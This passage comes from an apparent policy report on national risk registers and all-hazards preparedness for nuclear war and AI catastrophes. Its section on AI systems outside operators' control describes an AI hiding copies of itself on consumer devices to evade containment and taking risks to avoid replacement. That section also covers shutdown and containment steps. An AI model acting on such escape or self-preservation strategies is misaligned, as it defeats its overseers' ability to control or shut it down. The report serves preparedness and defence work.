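By these estimates, the missing risks are large enough to belong on the list, since they are comparable to a tsunami that New Zealand already plans for. A severe pandemic is several times worse than any of them. Where nuclear war ranks depends heavily on whose forecast officials believe. The table also understates nuclear war because it counts only extinction, and a war that most people survived is much more likely and could still kill many New Zealanders.

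### Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway

The Swiss government is more open about its method than New Zealand's. *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP), summarises 44 scenarios that 265 specialists helped to write or assess. They estimated the harm from each in Swiss francs and combined it with likelihood to get an expected loss per year. Pandemics and electricity shortages had much higher expected losses than the rest. For malicious events, the specialists judged plausibility instead of likelihood, based on the attacker's intent and ability and how feasible the attack would be.

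Several scenarios involve radioactive releases or armed conflict, but not nuclear war. In one, terrorists explode a dirty bomb outside a railway station. In another, a nuclear power station releases radioactivity for over two hours. In the armed conflict scenario, a confrontation with an authoritarian regime leads to "cyberattacks, sabotage and ground-to-air attacks". The volcanic scenario is an eruption abroad that disrupts European flights for several days. It does not cover an eruption the size of Tambora's, which could disrupt harvests worldwide.

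The way the Swiss choose their scenarios partly explains this. They look for hazards that could occur in Switzerland and have already caused serious damage there or elsewhere. This keeps the analysis close to the evidence, but makes it less likely to include an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, neither of which has happened. The experts also assess every hazard at the same "major" intensity, which makes the scenarios easier to compare but leaves out the most extreme versions.

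The Swiss list grew from 12 scenarios in the first edition in 2013 to 33 in 2015 and 44 in 2020, according to BABS's full report, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026). The 2025 update added three scenarios and dropped three, so the total is still 44. The full report cites Boyd and Wilson's 2023 paper as an example of academic criticism, so Swiss officials know of the argument.

Countries might find it difficult to add nuclear war to their assessments even if they agreed to include it. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war and nuclear winter would affect a country outside the fighting, and found that the method's highest impact categories were far too low. Yet of nine European assessments, only the Swiss and Dutch ones had impact categories whose upper end roughly matched the impact of COVID-19.

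The Netherlands gives outsiders a larger part in the work. Seven organisations wrote ANV's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) for the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security. They include the public health institute, a foreign policy think tank and both intelligence services. Their analysis combines secret intelligence with academic research, whereas in Britain the department responsible for a risk also estimates it. The Dutch analysis underlies a security strategy for 2023–2029. In June 2026, a government document published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) confirmed that both remain the framework for the whole government. According to a letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the analysts have since reported major shifts in four areas, including geopolitics and technology.

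Norwegian officials came closer to describing a global catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson found one sentence in Norway's assessment saying that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees. That may be the most destructive event in any of the national assessments they examined, but the Norwegian officials did not discuss its global consequences.

### The European Union's joint assessment

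The researcher Kevin Kohler compared how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re assessed five cross-border risks, including pandemics, nuclear accidents and solar storms. PreventionWeb's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* notes that the estimates differed considerably even though the countries face similar dangers. One country's estimates can also change over time. Swiss analysts put the annual chance of a particular severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The chance of such a storm over 30 years is 31% using the first estimate and 2% using the second.

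In March 2025 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the Preparedness Union Strategy, which adopts an all-hazards approach. One of its 30 main actions is a comprehensive EU assessment of risks and threats, which would consider natural disasters alongside cyberattacks, sabotage and armed aggression. The Commission planned the first assessment for 2026. In early December it was unclear whether officials had finished it or how much of it they would publish.

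A joint EU assessment could make member states use the same scenario for a solar storm or a volcanic eruption. It could also examine effects that no single member state sees in full, such as a collapse in food imports across the continent. Nuclear war will be harder to assess, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Commission depends on them for intelligence.

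The Commission has also had trouble getting countries to look at extreme events. Its guidance recommended that national assessments look 25 to 35 years ahead if possible and include any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income (€6 billion for a country with an income of €1 trillion). Boyd and Wilson point out that every global catastrophic risk would exceed this threshold, yet national assessments include few of them.

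### Sweden's change of name

Sweden renamed its Civil Contingencies Agency the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency on 1 January 2026. The new Swedish name, *Myndigheten för civilt försvar*, refers only to civil defence. The government created the agency in 2009, when civil emergencies seemed more pressing than war. It resumed civil defence planning in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

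The change suggests that a broad mandate shifts with security conditions, but it is weak evidence that the agency has abandoned other dangers. It still works on fires, floods and other peacetime emergencies. Budgets, staffing and exercises would be better evidence of its priorities than its name. New Zealand responded to a similar decline in security in almost the opposite way, by defining "national security" more narrowly and keeping the broader work under "resilience".

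A stronger focus on war could help other kinds of preparedness. In a letter, the Dutch government argues that a society able to withstand military conflict also needs to withstand floods, pandemics and long failures of energy or data networks (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Such a shift might help preparations for nuclear attack most, and those for a volcanic winter or an AI accident least.

### Why global catastrophes fit national lists badly

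A national assessment usually begins with events inside the country, but a global catastrophe may start on another continent and reach the country through trade. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and threatened New Zealand's fuel supply, a small example of this problem. In *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, a press release published by Scoop in May, Boyd says that his team published on this weakness in 2023 and that the foreign ministry modelled the same scenario in July 2025. Other countries could still produce fuel and ship it by different routes, but they might not be able to after a nuclear war.

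The consequences also cross the boundaries between ministries. If a nuclear winter followed a northern war, New Zealand's register would divide the work roughly like this:

- the Treasury, the foreign ministry and the Ministry for Primary Industries would deal with lost trade;
- the business ministry would deal with energy and telecommunications;
- the Ministry of Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport would deal with transport and water;
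- the Ministry of Health would deal with any radiation.

Each has a reason to plan for its own part, but a diesel shortage would affect farms, lorries and hospital generators at once, and somebody would have to decide which to supply first. DPMC could arrange for that decision to be made beforehand. Stauffer and colleagues recommend this kind of central leadership because global catastrophes are too large for emergency agencies to take on as one more task.

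Their report for the UN also suggests that a government could examine a dozen subjects in depth without expanding its register to hundreds of entries. They surveyed disaster experts about a UN list of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and international armed conflict. The team separately added climate change and AI, which was not on the UN list, as processes that could create or worsen other hazards. The survey may miss dangers outside the experts' experience.

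International institutions do not fill the gaps that national assessments leave. In their 2019 survey of global governance, Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covered nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without strong enforcement. Almost no international rules covered cyberwarfare. Talks on autonomous weapons had made little progress, partly because the great powers showed little interest.

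The largest gap they found in AI was the development of systems with human-level abilities or beyond, which no international law addressed directly. Companies and researchers had to govern themselves. A 2017 survey found 45 projects working towards such systems, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research. These findings on governance are now out of date. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and several governments test new models. But the Act applies to models placed on the European market, so a developer elsewhere could still cause a catastrophe with a system it never sold in Europe.

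## Which preparations serve both nuclear and AI catastrophes?

Preparations for nuclear and AI catastrophes overlap most in keeping people alive afterwards, by getting them food, water, medical care and electricity. They overlap much less in detecting the danger, and hardly at all in preventing it. A government that could look after its people through a month-long national blackout would cope better with a nuclear war or an AI-assisted attack on the grid, but that ability would do little to make either less likely.

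### Planning for common consequences

FEMA applies the all-hazards approach through its core capabilities. Communities list the threats that would challenge them most, work out how much of each capability they would need for each threat, and compare that with what they have. Suppose a county expects to shelter 8,000 people after a flood and 20,000 after an earthquake, but has room for only 5,000. It needs 15,000 more places, which it can use in either disaster. The county bases its target on the threat that requires the most shelter, so if it leaves a nuclear attack on the nearest city off its list, the target may be far too low.

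FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* identifies four capabilities that remain difficult to build: mass care, public information and warning, infrastructure systems, and cybersecurity. People would need the first three after either a nuclear or an AI-assisted attack, while cybersecurity matters more for AI. From 2019 to 2023, communities consistently reported cyberattacks as their most likely threat, though in 2023 they expected earthquakes and hurricanes to strain their capabilities most. The report does not cover how prepared the owners of critical infrastructure are, though they would do much of the repair work.

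The UK Government likewise says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause". It maintains national stockpiles and teams of expert responders. Its 2026 guide overstates what these can do when it says they can protect society in any emergency, because it also acknowledges that the standard response to a water failure may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose their supply or the outage lasts for weeks.

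### What a count of shared capabilities can prove

In 2005 GAO found that 30 of DHS's 36 "target capabilities" for emergencies, or 83%, applied to both terrorism and other disasters. DHS had started with 15 scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks, including a homemade nuclear bomb and a cyberattack. Its planners listed more than 1,600 tasks, picked out about 300 critical ones, and identified the 36 capabilities that covered them.

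Five of the six exceptions concerned prevention, such as analysing intelligence. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure against attack, though GAO thought this included measures with wider uses, such as shatterproof glass, which protects people from both bombs and storms. DHS officials separately estimated that about 80% of responders' tasks would be needed in every scenario.

GAO also asked emergency services departments how terrorism compares with other disasters. Of the 54 that answered about response, 37 said that responding to terrorism was mostly or very similar. Of the 52 that answered about prevention, 29 said that terrorism was mostly or very different. This is good evidence that one system of planning and training can serve the response to both kinds of emergency.

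The count is weaker evidence of how well prepared anyone is. A village with one ambulance and a city with a hundred both have some capability for "triage and pre-hospital treatment". GAO warned that a terrorist attack might require more capabilities at the same time, and more people and equipment for each. Twelve of the departments it interviewed felt least prepared for radiological and biological attacks, even though most of the capabilities involved were on the shared list.

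The total also depends on how officials draw up the list. DHS combined the responses to weapons of mass destruction and hazardous material spills into one capability, so GAO counted it as shared. Each capability also counts equally, although warning the public may save far more lives than managing donations. No scenario involved a nuclear war between states or an AI system acting on its own, so the 83% is not an estimate of how many capabilities those two emergencies share.

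### Nine functions compared

A comparison of nuclear and AI emergencies has to look at what each function would involve. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Function | What a nuclear emergency needs | What an AI emergency needs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Missile detection, fallout forecasts | Reports from developers and network operators, agreed danger signs | Partial: alert systems |
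| Continuity of government | Surviving leaders, protected sites | Communications and records that officials can trust | Partial: succession rules, backup radios, paper procedures |
| Public communication | Advice on shelter, fallout and food | Proof that official messages are genuine | Large: broadcasters, spokespeople, advice on supplies |
| Exercises | Practice with false warnings and destroyed cities | Practice with ambiguous evidence and shutdown decisions | Partial: the same senior officials, drills without phones |
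| Stockpiles | Food for years of poor harvests, radiation medicines | Fuel, food and medicine for a long blackout, clean copies of software | Large: food, water, fuel, common medicines |
| Infrastructure repair | Replacement of destroyed equipment, decontamination | Removal of attackers from control systems | Large: crews, spare parts, an order of priority |
| Medical surge | Care for burns, blast injuries and radiation sickness | Care for patients who depend on electricity, or for victims of an engineered disease | Partial: triage, beds, reserve staff |
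| Technical assessment | Experts on weapons, fallout and climate | Experts on AI models and computer networks | Small: a route for advice to reach leaders |
| Prevention | Arms control, lower tensions | Safe design, oversight of AI systems | Almost none |

Warning systems for nuclear attack would be partly useful in an AI emergency. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, and officials can then warn the public through sirens, broadcasts and phone alerts. They could send the same alerts about an AI emergency, but they might not know that one had begun. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on the best warning signs that an AI system is escaping human control, and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relies on developers to test and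 monitor their own models.

It is also unclear who would make the announcement. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when their feeds are full of false messages. People need to know whether to stay indoors after a nuclear attack, but in an AI emergency they may first need to know whether the instruction is real. A national broadcaster with its own generators and familiar presenters would help in both cases.

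Succession rules and paper procedures would help in both nuclear and AI emergencies, while bunkers would mainly help in a nuclear war. Continuity plans for nuclear war have to protect leaders from being killed, but in an AI emergency leaders might be alive and unable to trust their computers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because interruptions at data centres could put vital government functions at risk. Keeping data centres online could conflict with an emergency response, however, if they were running the AI system that officials needed to stop.

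Senior officials can practise for both threats with similar exercises. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis. The real committee could also meet in a nuclear crisis, so practice at deciding quickly on poor evidence should carry over. Knowledge specific to one threat would be less useful for the other, since knowing when to distrust a radar warning would not help members decide whether to shut down a cloud computing company.

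Food stockpiles are among the most widely useful preparations, but some newer ideas for feeding people after a catastrophe would work in fewer situations. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists foods that people could produce with little sunlight, including protein made from natural gas and sugar made from wood. Most of these need working industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) argues that large American food reserves would give the country time to produce alternatives even without foreign trade, but it assumes undamaged infrastructure. A protein factory could therefore help after a distant nuclear war but not during a national blackout, whereas stored grain would help in both.

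Power grids are vulnerable to both threats. Moersdorf and colleagues note that a single nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the contiguous United States, and that coordinated cyberattacks could also disable grids. Manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to make some large transformers, so a reserve of spares would be valuable whenever transformers were lost. If a cyberattack left the equipment intact, engineers would instead have to remove the attackers from the control systems before reconnecting anything.

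The value of extra medical capacity depends on the number of patients as well as the type of injury or illness. A region that can treat 2,000 extra patients could handle a blackout that endangered 1,500 people, but after a nuclear explosion that injured 60,000, it would have no room for 97% of them, even if every hospital survived. If the emergency were an engineered disease, crowding patients into emergency wards could spread it. The same reserve nurses might help in all three cases, but they would need different training and protective equipment for each.

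### RAND's table of mitigations

Willis and colleagues sorted possible measures against their six threats into four groups, by whether they make the event less likely, interrupt its causes, reduce the harm, or help with response and recovery. The preventive measures for nuclear war and AI have almost nothing in common. For nuclear war, they list reducing international tensions, cutting the number and power of weapons, missile defence, and striking an enemy's weapons to limit the damage. For AI, they list building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, monitoring models in use, and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw them.

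Willis and colleagues recommend continued human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk domains. Nuclear command is such a domain, so this oversight could also prevent a nuclear war, though not one that started for reasons unrelated to AI.

For response and recovery after nuclear war, the table recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies and arranging for continuity of government. For AI, it lists response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. This fits badly with the rest of the study, which treats AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. If AI helped someone create a pandemic, the faster development of medicines that the table recommends for pandemics would still help. If AI contributed to a nuclear war, survivors would still need the stockpiles.

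Experts in counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness plan for emergencies without knowing the exact nature or timing of the threat. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from these fields and works with three plausible scenarios, one of which is loss of control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise concludes that, given this uncertainty, governments need greater awareness and a fast response.

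According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk (2025)*, China's government also lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its new National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. This does not show that China has a workable response, but its officials evidently thought a general emergency plan could cover AI.

RAND's later research also moved in this direction. In 2025 Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers prepare rapid containment measures, agree when to escalate a problem and hold regular exercises. They also recommended that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. They warned that firewalls and malware detection might be insufficient, and that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

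Some pathways have become easier to describe as companies put AI into essential services. *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky), points out that a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water. Emergency planners already know what people need when that happens. RAND's "not applicable" is therefore wrong for AI failures with familiar consequences, though it may still be right for an AI system that nobody can bring back under control.

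Pendleton and colleagues also give a reason to worry about the shared capacity. AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, and the operators of those services increasingly depend on AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. A utility could thus keep its emergency plan but lose the staff who know how to carry it out by hand.

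*Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) proposes keeping people trained for essential jobs even where AI has improved the work. Its example is COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use but few programmers learn. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. A reserve of grid operators or water engineers would be useful after either a nuclear attack or an AI failure, but governments would have to pay for skills they hoped never to use.

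### A nuclear war abroad

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The war involves 250 weapons, each as powerful as 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and produces 37 million tonnes of soot. In the third year after the war, when yields would be lowest, most countries lose 50–100% of their imports of these crops, mainly because harvests collapse in the main exporting countries. The real losses could be larger, because the model cuts each country's exports in proportion to its harvest, while governments facing shortages might ban exports altogether.

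If a country that normally imports 40% of its food lost a quarter of its own harvest, home-grown food would meet 45% of normal demand. Imports would meet between nothing and 20%, leaving a gap of 35–55% that a stockpile could help cover.

| Policy | Shortfall, as a share of normal demand | How long a 90-day food reserve would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| No rationing | 35–55% | 5 to 8 months |
| Rationing that cuts demand by a fifth | 15–35% | 8 to 20 months |

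Rationing would help more than enlarging the stockpile by half, but neither would be enough for several years of poor harvests. The country would also have to change its crops, feed less grain to animals and find other foods. Government responses also affect the global death toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation (2026)* cites an estimate that 260 million to 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a nuclear war, depending partly on the amount of soot and how food systems adapt.

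Most of the other functions would be easier to perform than after an attack at home. Ministers would still be in office, hospitals would still be standing, and the public would hear about the war before food ran short. Officials would need to ration diesel, discourage hoarding through clear public messages, and have climate and crop specialists advise farmers. An ordinary hurricane plan would help little with any of this, because it relies on supplies from elsewhere.

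### An AI-enabled blackout at home

Suppose attackers use AI to find flaws in the control systems of power companies and phone networks, and shut down both across a country. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, reports that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The coalition is an industry group that stands to gain from more spending on the subject, but its warning resembles the one in the UK register.

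According to the British guide, a total grid failure would cut power to consumers without generators instantly and without warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would fail soon afterwards. Phone alerts might not arrive, so the government would need broadcast radio and people going door to door. Hospitals would switch to generators. If a hospital held four days' fuel and the blackout lasted ten days, it would need another six days' fuel from depots whose pumps require electricity.

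An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for stronger US civil defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and drone strikes. Nearly all of this would be useful practice for a nuclear attack. RAND's table lists civil defence only for nuclear war, where it means bomb shelters, evacuation and moving potential targets apart. Those measures would not end a blackout, but neighbourhood volunteers and local water stores could help both in a blackout and after a nuclear attack.

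Repairs would require specialists as well as the usual storm crews, because attackers who still had access could shut the power down again after engineers restored it. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* expects that effective ways of making services resilient will often come from outside cybersecurity. For example, no software flaw can disable a valve that workers can turn by hand.

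The blackout would threaten food supplies if it spread worldwide. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that a global loss of electrical infrastructure would reduce yields of major crops by 15–37% in the first year, and by 35–48% once farmers ran out of stored fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. In the trade model of Jehn and colleagues, such a loss reduces most countries' food imports by 25–50%. Food reserves and rationing plans would then matter as much as after the distant nuclear war, although farmers would lack fuel instead of sunlight.

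### An AI system outside its operators' control

General emergency capacity is less useful when the AI system itself is the adversary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and sets out five steps for the costly cases.

| Step | What it requires | Does general emergency capacity help? |
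|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring of AI models and networks | Hardly |
| Verification | Experts who can tell a real loss of control from a false alarm | Hardly |
| Containment | Power to isolate data centres, networks or electricity supplies | Indirectly, by making shutdowns less harmful |
| Threat neutralisation | Removal of the system and any hidden copies | Hardly |
| Recovery | Food, medicine, electricity and working government | Yes |

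Containment could range from isolating a system in one data centre to closing networks across a country. In the most extreme cases, governments would shut down power and production, which Gruetzemacher expects would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Leaders might hesitate to order a shutdown even when it was necessary. Better reserves would reduce the harm and so make them more willing.

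A simple model shows how this works. Let p be the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe if left running, L the number of deaths in that catastrophe, C the number of deaths from a shutdown, and q the probability that the shutdown works. A leader who wants to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown if

p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100 million, C is 2 million and the shutdown is certain to work. The leader should order the shutdown if p is above 2%. If food and medicine reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 500,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%. If the shutdown then has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 1%. These numbers are invented, and in a real crisis nobody would know p so precisely. A lower threshold would also mean more shutdowns in response to false alarms, so good verification is still needed even with reserves.

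Some ordinary emergency work could be harmful in an AI catastrophe. After a storm, crews try to restore electricity and communications as fast as possible. If humans had lost control of an AI system, doing this could reconnect it to the computers it needs. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when governments relaxed containment. Emergency managers would therefore need AI specialists to tell them what to leave switched off, and might have to keep people alive without normal services for much longer than their plans assume.

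If humans could not regain control, no response plan would work. Useful preparations would have to be made beforehand, through what Gruetzemacher calls resilience to impossible scenarios. For example, engineers could make robots obtain regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment, or fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass. Both are specialist engineering projects, and a larger food reserve could not replace them.

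Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take over, by making success less certain. But the same paper notes that a system might take large risks anyway if it expects its developers to replace it soon. Deterrence is a weaker reason to build food reserves than their usefulness in other disasters.

Gradual loss of control to AI fits emergency planning worst. Over several years, institutions could become so dependent on AI that people lose the skills or authority to overrule it. People might never need evacuation, shelter or food parcels. Keeping human operators trained could help, but that is more a permanent employment policy than an emergency response.

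### Threats that nobody has foreseen

The shared functions may also help with a threat that nobody has anticipated. The UK Government says it prepares for consequences that different risks share partly because it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold. Price makes a similar case about jobs, advising leaders to make choices that leave people less at risk if forecasts about AI prove wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, which would give general resilience more chances to help.

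The value of this insurance depends on how many threats it covers. Suppose several threats each cause an average of 1,000 deaths over some period. For the same money, a government could either halve the deaths from one of them or build reserves that cut deaths by a fifth in every disaster that disrupts supplies.

| Threats that the reserves help with | Lives saved by the specialised measure | Lives saved by the reserves |
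|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 |

A planner who knows of two such threats would choose the specialised measure. General capacity, such as reserves of food and water, also protects against unforeseen threats, as long as their consequences are familiar. The reserves would have been the better choice if a third, unforeseen threat also disrupted supplies, but the worse choice if that threat were an AI system that killed people in a way the reserves could not prevent.

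It can also fail when several emergencies need it at the same time. FEMA reports that the number of open disaster declarations in the United States has rarely dropped below 836 since January 2020, and peaked at 1,016 in 2022. Many of those disasters were probably in long-term recovery and did not need emergency crews, but they still occupied staff. A nuclear war or a global cyberattack would affect many places at once, so neighbours who normally lend each other crews and generators would need them at home.

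Agencies can easily abuse the argument from unforeseen threats, since almost any spending might be useful one day. It is better to test a capability in a scenario that its designers did not have in mind. For example, an agency that built its shelters and stockpiles for hurricanes could run an exercise in which phones and electricity fail nationwide, no other region can help, and specialists ask it not to restore the network.

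## Does a broad mandate make an agency neglect part of its work?

A broad mandate tends to make an agency neglect part of its work, but which part depends heavily on politics. Economic theory suggests that emergency agencies will favour floods and storms, because everyone can see how well an agency handles them. American agencies did so in the 1990s, but they concentrated on nuclear attack in the 1950s and on terrorism after 2001.

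### Rewards for visible work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could reward results. Their answer starts from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks. For example, some Americans wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

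In the model, an employer raises a worker's pay by αᵢ for each extra unit of measured effort on task i. The worker keeps adding effort until

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

where t lists the effort going into every task, and Cᵢ(t) is what one more unit of effort on task i costs the worker. If all the tasks draw on the same time and attention, an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. A worker who gets a bonus for one task and nothing for another will therefore spend all their time on the task with the bonus. Both tasks get attention only if the rewards are equal, and if the employer can't measure one of them, the only way to equalise the rewards is to set both to zero.

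Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will still do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. A homeowner who cares most about a builder's attention to detail, which is hard to measure, should therefore pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for finishing on time.

An emergency agency has a similar problem. Floods test it every year, but an AI catastrophe might never do so. Martin Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year, which implies about a 4% chance of one during a director's four-year term.

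In a simple model, an agency's staff will willingly do 80 units of work a year. Doing x units of work on one kind of danger saves an expected 10√x lives a year, so each extra unit saves slightly fewer lives than the one before. Congress can fix the budget and ask staff to split their work evenly among dangers, or it can reward good flood results with more money and better careers. With the rewards, staff do 100 units instead of 80.

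| Arrangement | Units on floods | Units on nuclear and AI catastrophe | Expected lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with a fixed budget | 40 | 40 | 126 |
| One agency with rewards for flood results | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two half-size agencies, with rewards only for the flood agency | 50 | 40 | 134 |

When Congress rewards flood results, the single agency works a quarter harder but saves fewer lives. Splitting the agency works best because Congress can then reward flood work without drawing anyone away from work on catastrophes. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that, for jobs in general, one worker should get the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another should get the rest. In practice, though, a catastrophe agency would have to keep its funding year after year without being able to show results.

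The all-or-nothing outcome in the middle row depends on the assumption that work on floods takes time away from work on catastrophes and does nothing to help it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that make each other easier, in which case rewarding the measurable task increases effort on both. Much of the argument over all-hazards institutions is about which case describes them better.

Employers can also protect a task without measuring it, by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A legislature could apply the same idea by reserving part of an agency's budget for work on rare catastrophes.

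### Timber, owls and bank robbers

Congress can cut an agency's budget, hold unpleasant hearings and change its responsibilities. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that these incentives, though weaker than a commission, produce a similar distortion. Agencies will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them.

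An agency could measure the neglected goal better, but Biber, a law professor, sees several obstacles. Good measurements can be expensive. A researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking one major bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year. Some goals, such as scenic beauty, are subjective. Agencies also attract staff with a clear mission, and people who joined for that mission may have little interest in measuring anything else.

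Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which began with responsibility for timber and water. Congress added wildlife and recreation to its legal duties in 1960 and strengthened the environmental requirements in 1976. The Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. It was also slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which lived in the old forests that loggers were cutting. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it was heavily focused on timber.

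President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the money also pushed for more timber, as Biber acknowledges, so the Forest Service may have neglected wildlife because of that pressure rather than because owls are hard to count. The FBI is a better example of an agency neglecting the harder parts of its mandate. For a long time it concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and carried less risk of corruption.

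Biber reviews several remedies for this neglect. Congress can take back difficult decisions, split the agency, or order it to develop better measures. It can also give a second agency the right to comment on the first agency's decisions or the power to block them. The power to block protects neglected goals better than the right to comment, but it brings more disputes and lawsuits.

An exercise is probably the closest thing to a measurement for rare catastrophes, because it gives officials a visible result before any disaster happens. The 2022 Act's lack of a deadline for its exercise is therefore more serious than it might seem.

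### When sharing is worth some neglect

Supporters of broad mandates reply that joint work is cheaper and gives people more practice. At a US congressional hearing in the mid-1970s, they defended using the same staff for nuclear and natural disasters. They argued that emergency workers could perfect their skills on the disasters most common in their area, and that the country would not need a large force devoted solely to civil defence like the Soviet Union's. The Soviet government reportedly spent over $1 billion a year preparing for nuclear attack, while US federal spending varied between $70 million and $200 million.

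Separate agencies can also fail to work together. When somebody sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no established links with the FBI, according to *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow 2006). The CDC had never needed them, because it knew anthrax as a disease of farm animals and farm workers. One CDC official reached the right part of the FBI only because she had befriended an agent at an unrelated conference the year before. Perrow, a sociologist, thinks frequent drills and meetings would solve such problems better than a merger.

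A simple condition compares the savings from sharing with the losses from neglect. Combining two offices is worthwhile if

s × K > d × V

where K is the yearly cost of running them separately, s the share of that cost saved by combining them, V the yearly value of catastrophe work done properly, and d the share of that value lost through neglect.

If the offices cost $200 million a year and a merger saves 20%, it frees $40 million a year. If catastrophe work is worth $100 million a year, the merger is worthwhile as long as neglect destroys less than 40% of that value. But the work could be worth much more. Preparations that would save 100,000 lives in a nuclear war with a 1% annual probability save an expected 1,000 lives a year. If the government values each life at $10 million, the preparations are worth $10 billion a year, and the merger is a mistake if neglect destroys more than 0.4%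 of that value.

Saving money is therefore a poor reason to combine catastrophe work with anything else. A better reason is that practice on ordinary disasters might improve it. If practice adds a share g to the value of catastrophe work, the condition becomes

s × K + g × V > d × V

When V is very large, the cost savings hardly matter and the question is whether g is greater than d. GAO's 2005 count of shared capabilities suggests that practice could help a lot in responding to a catastrophe but very little in preventing one.

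A merger may also raise costs for years before it saves anything. Perrow cites a letter in which the head of GAO told Congress that mergers of private companies take five to seven years to work, and that government mergers are harder. When Congress created DHS, it combined 22 agencies that had 650 separate computer systems.

### Civil defence, 1948–1979

American civil defence was supposed to cover all hazards from the start. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) describes a 1948 report by Russell Hopley, the official in charge of civil defence planning. Hopley wanted a peacetime organisation that would help in natural disasters even if the country never needed it in a war.

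The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. Congress responded with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which put preparing for an attack ahead of preparing for natural disasters. The new Federal Civil Defense Administration sent almost 400 million pieces of literature to American homes. Families built shelters, and children learned to "duck and cover".

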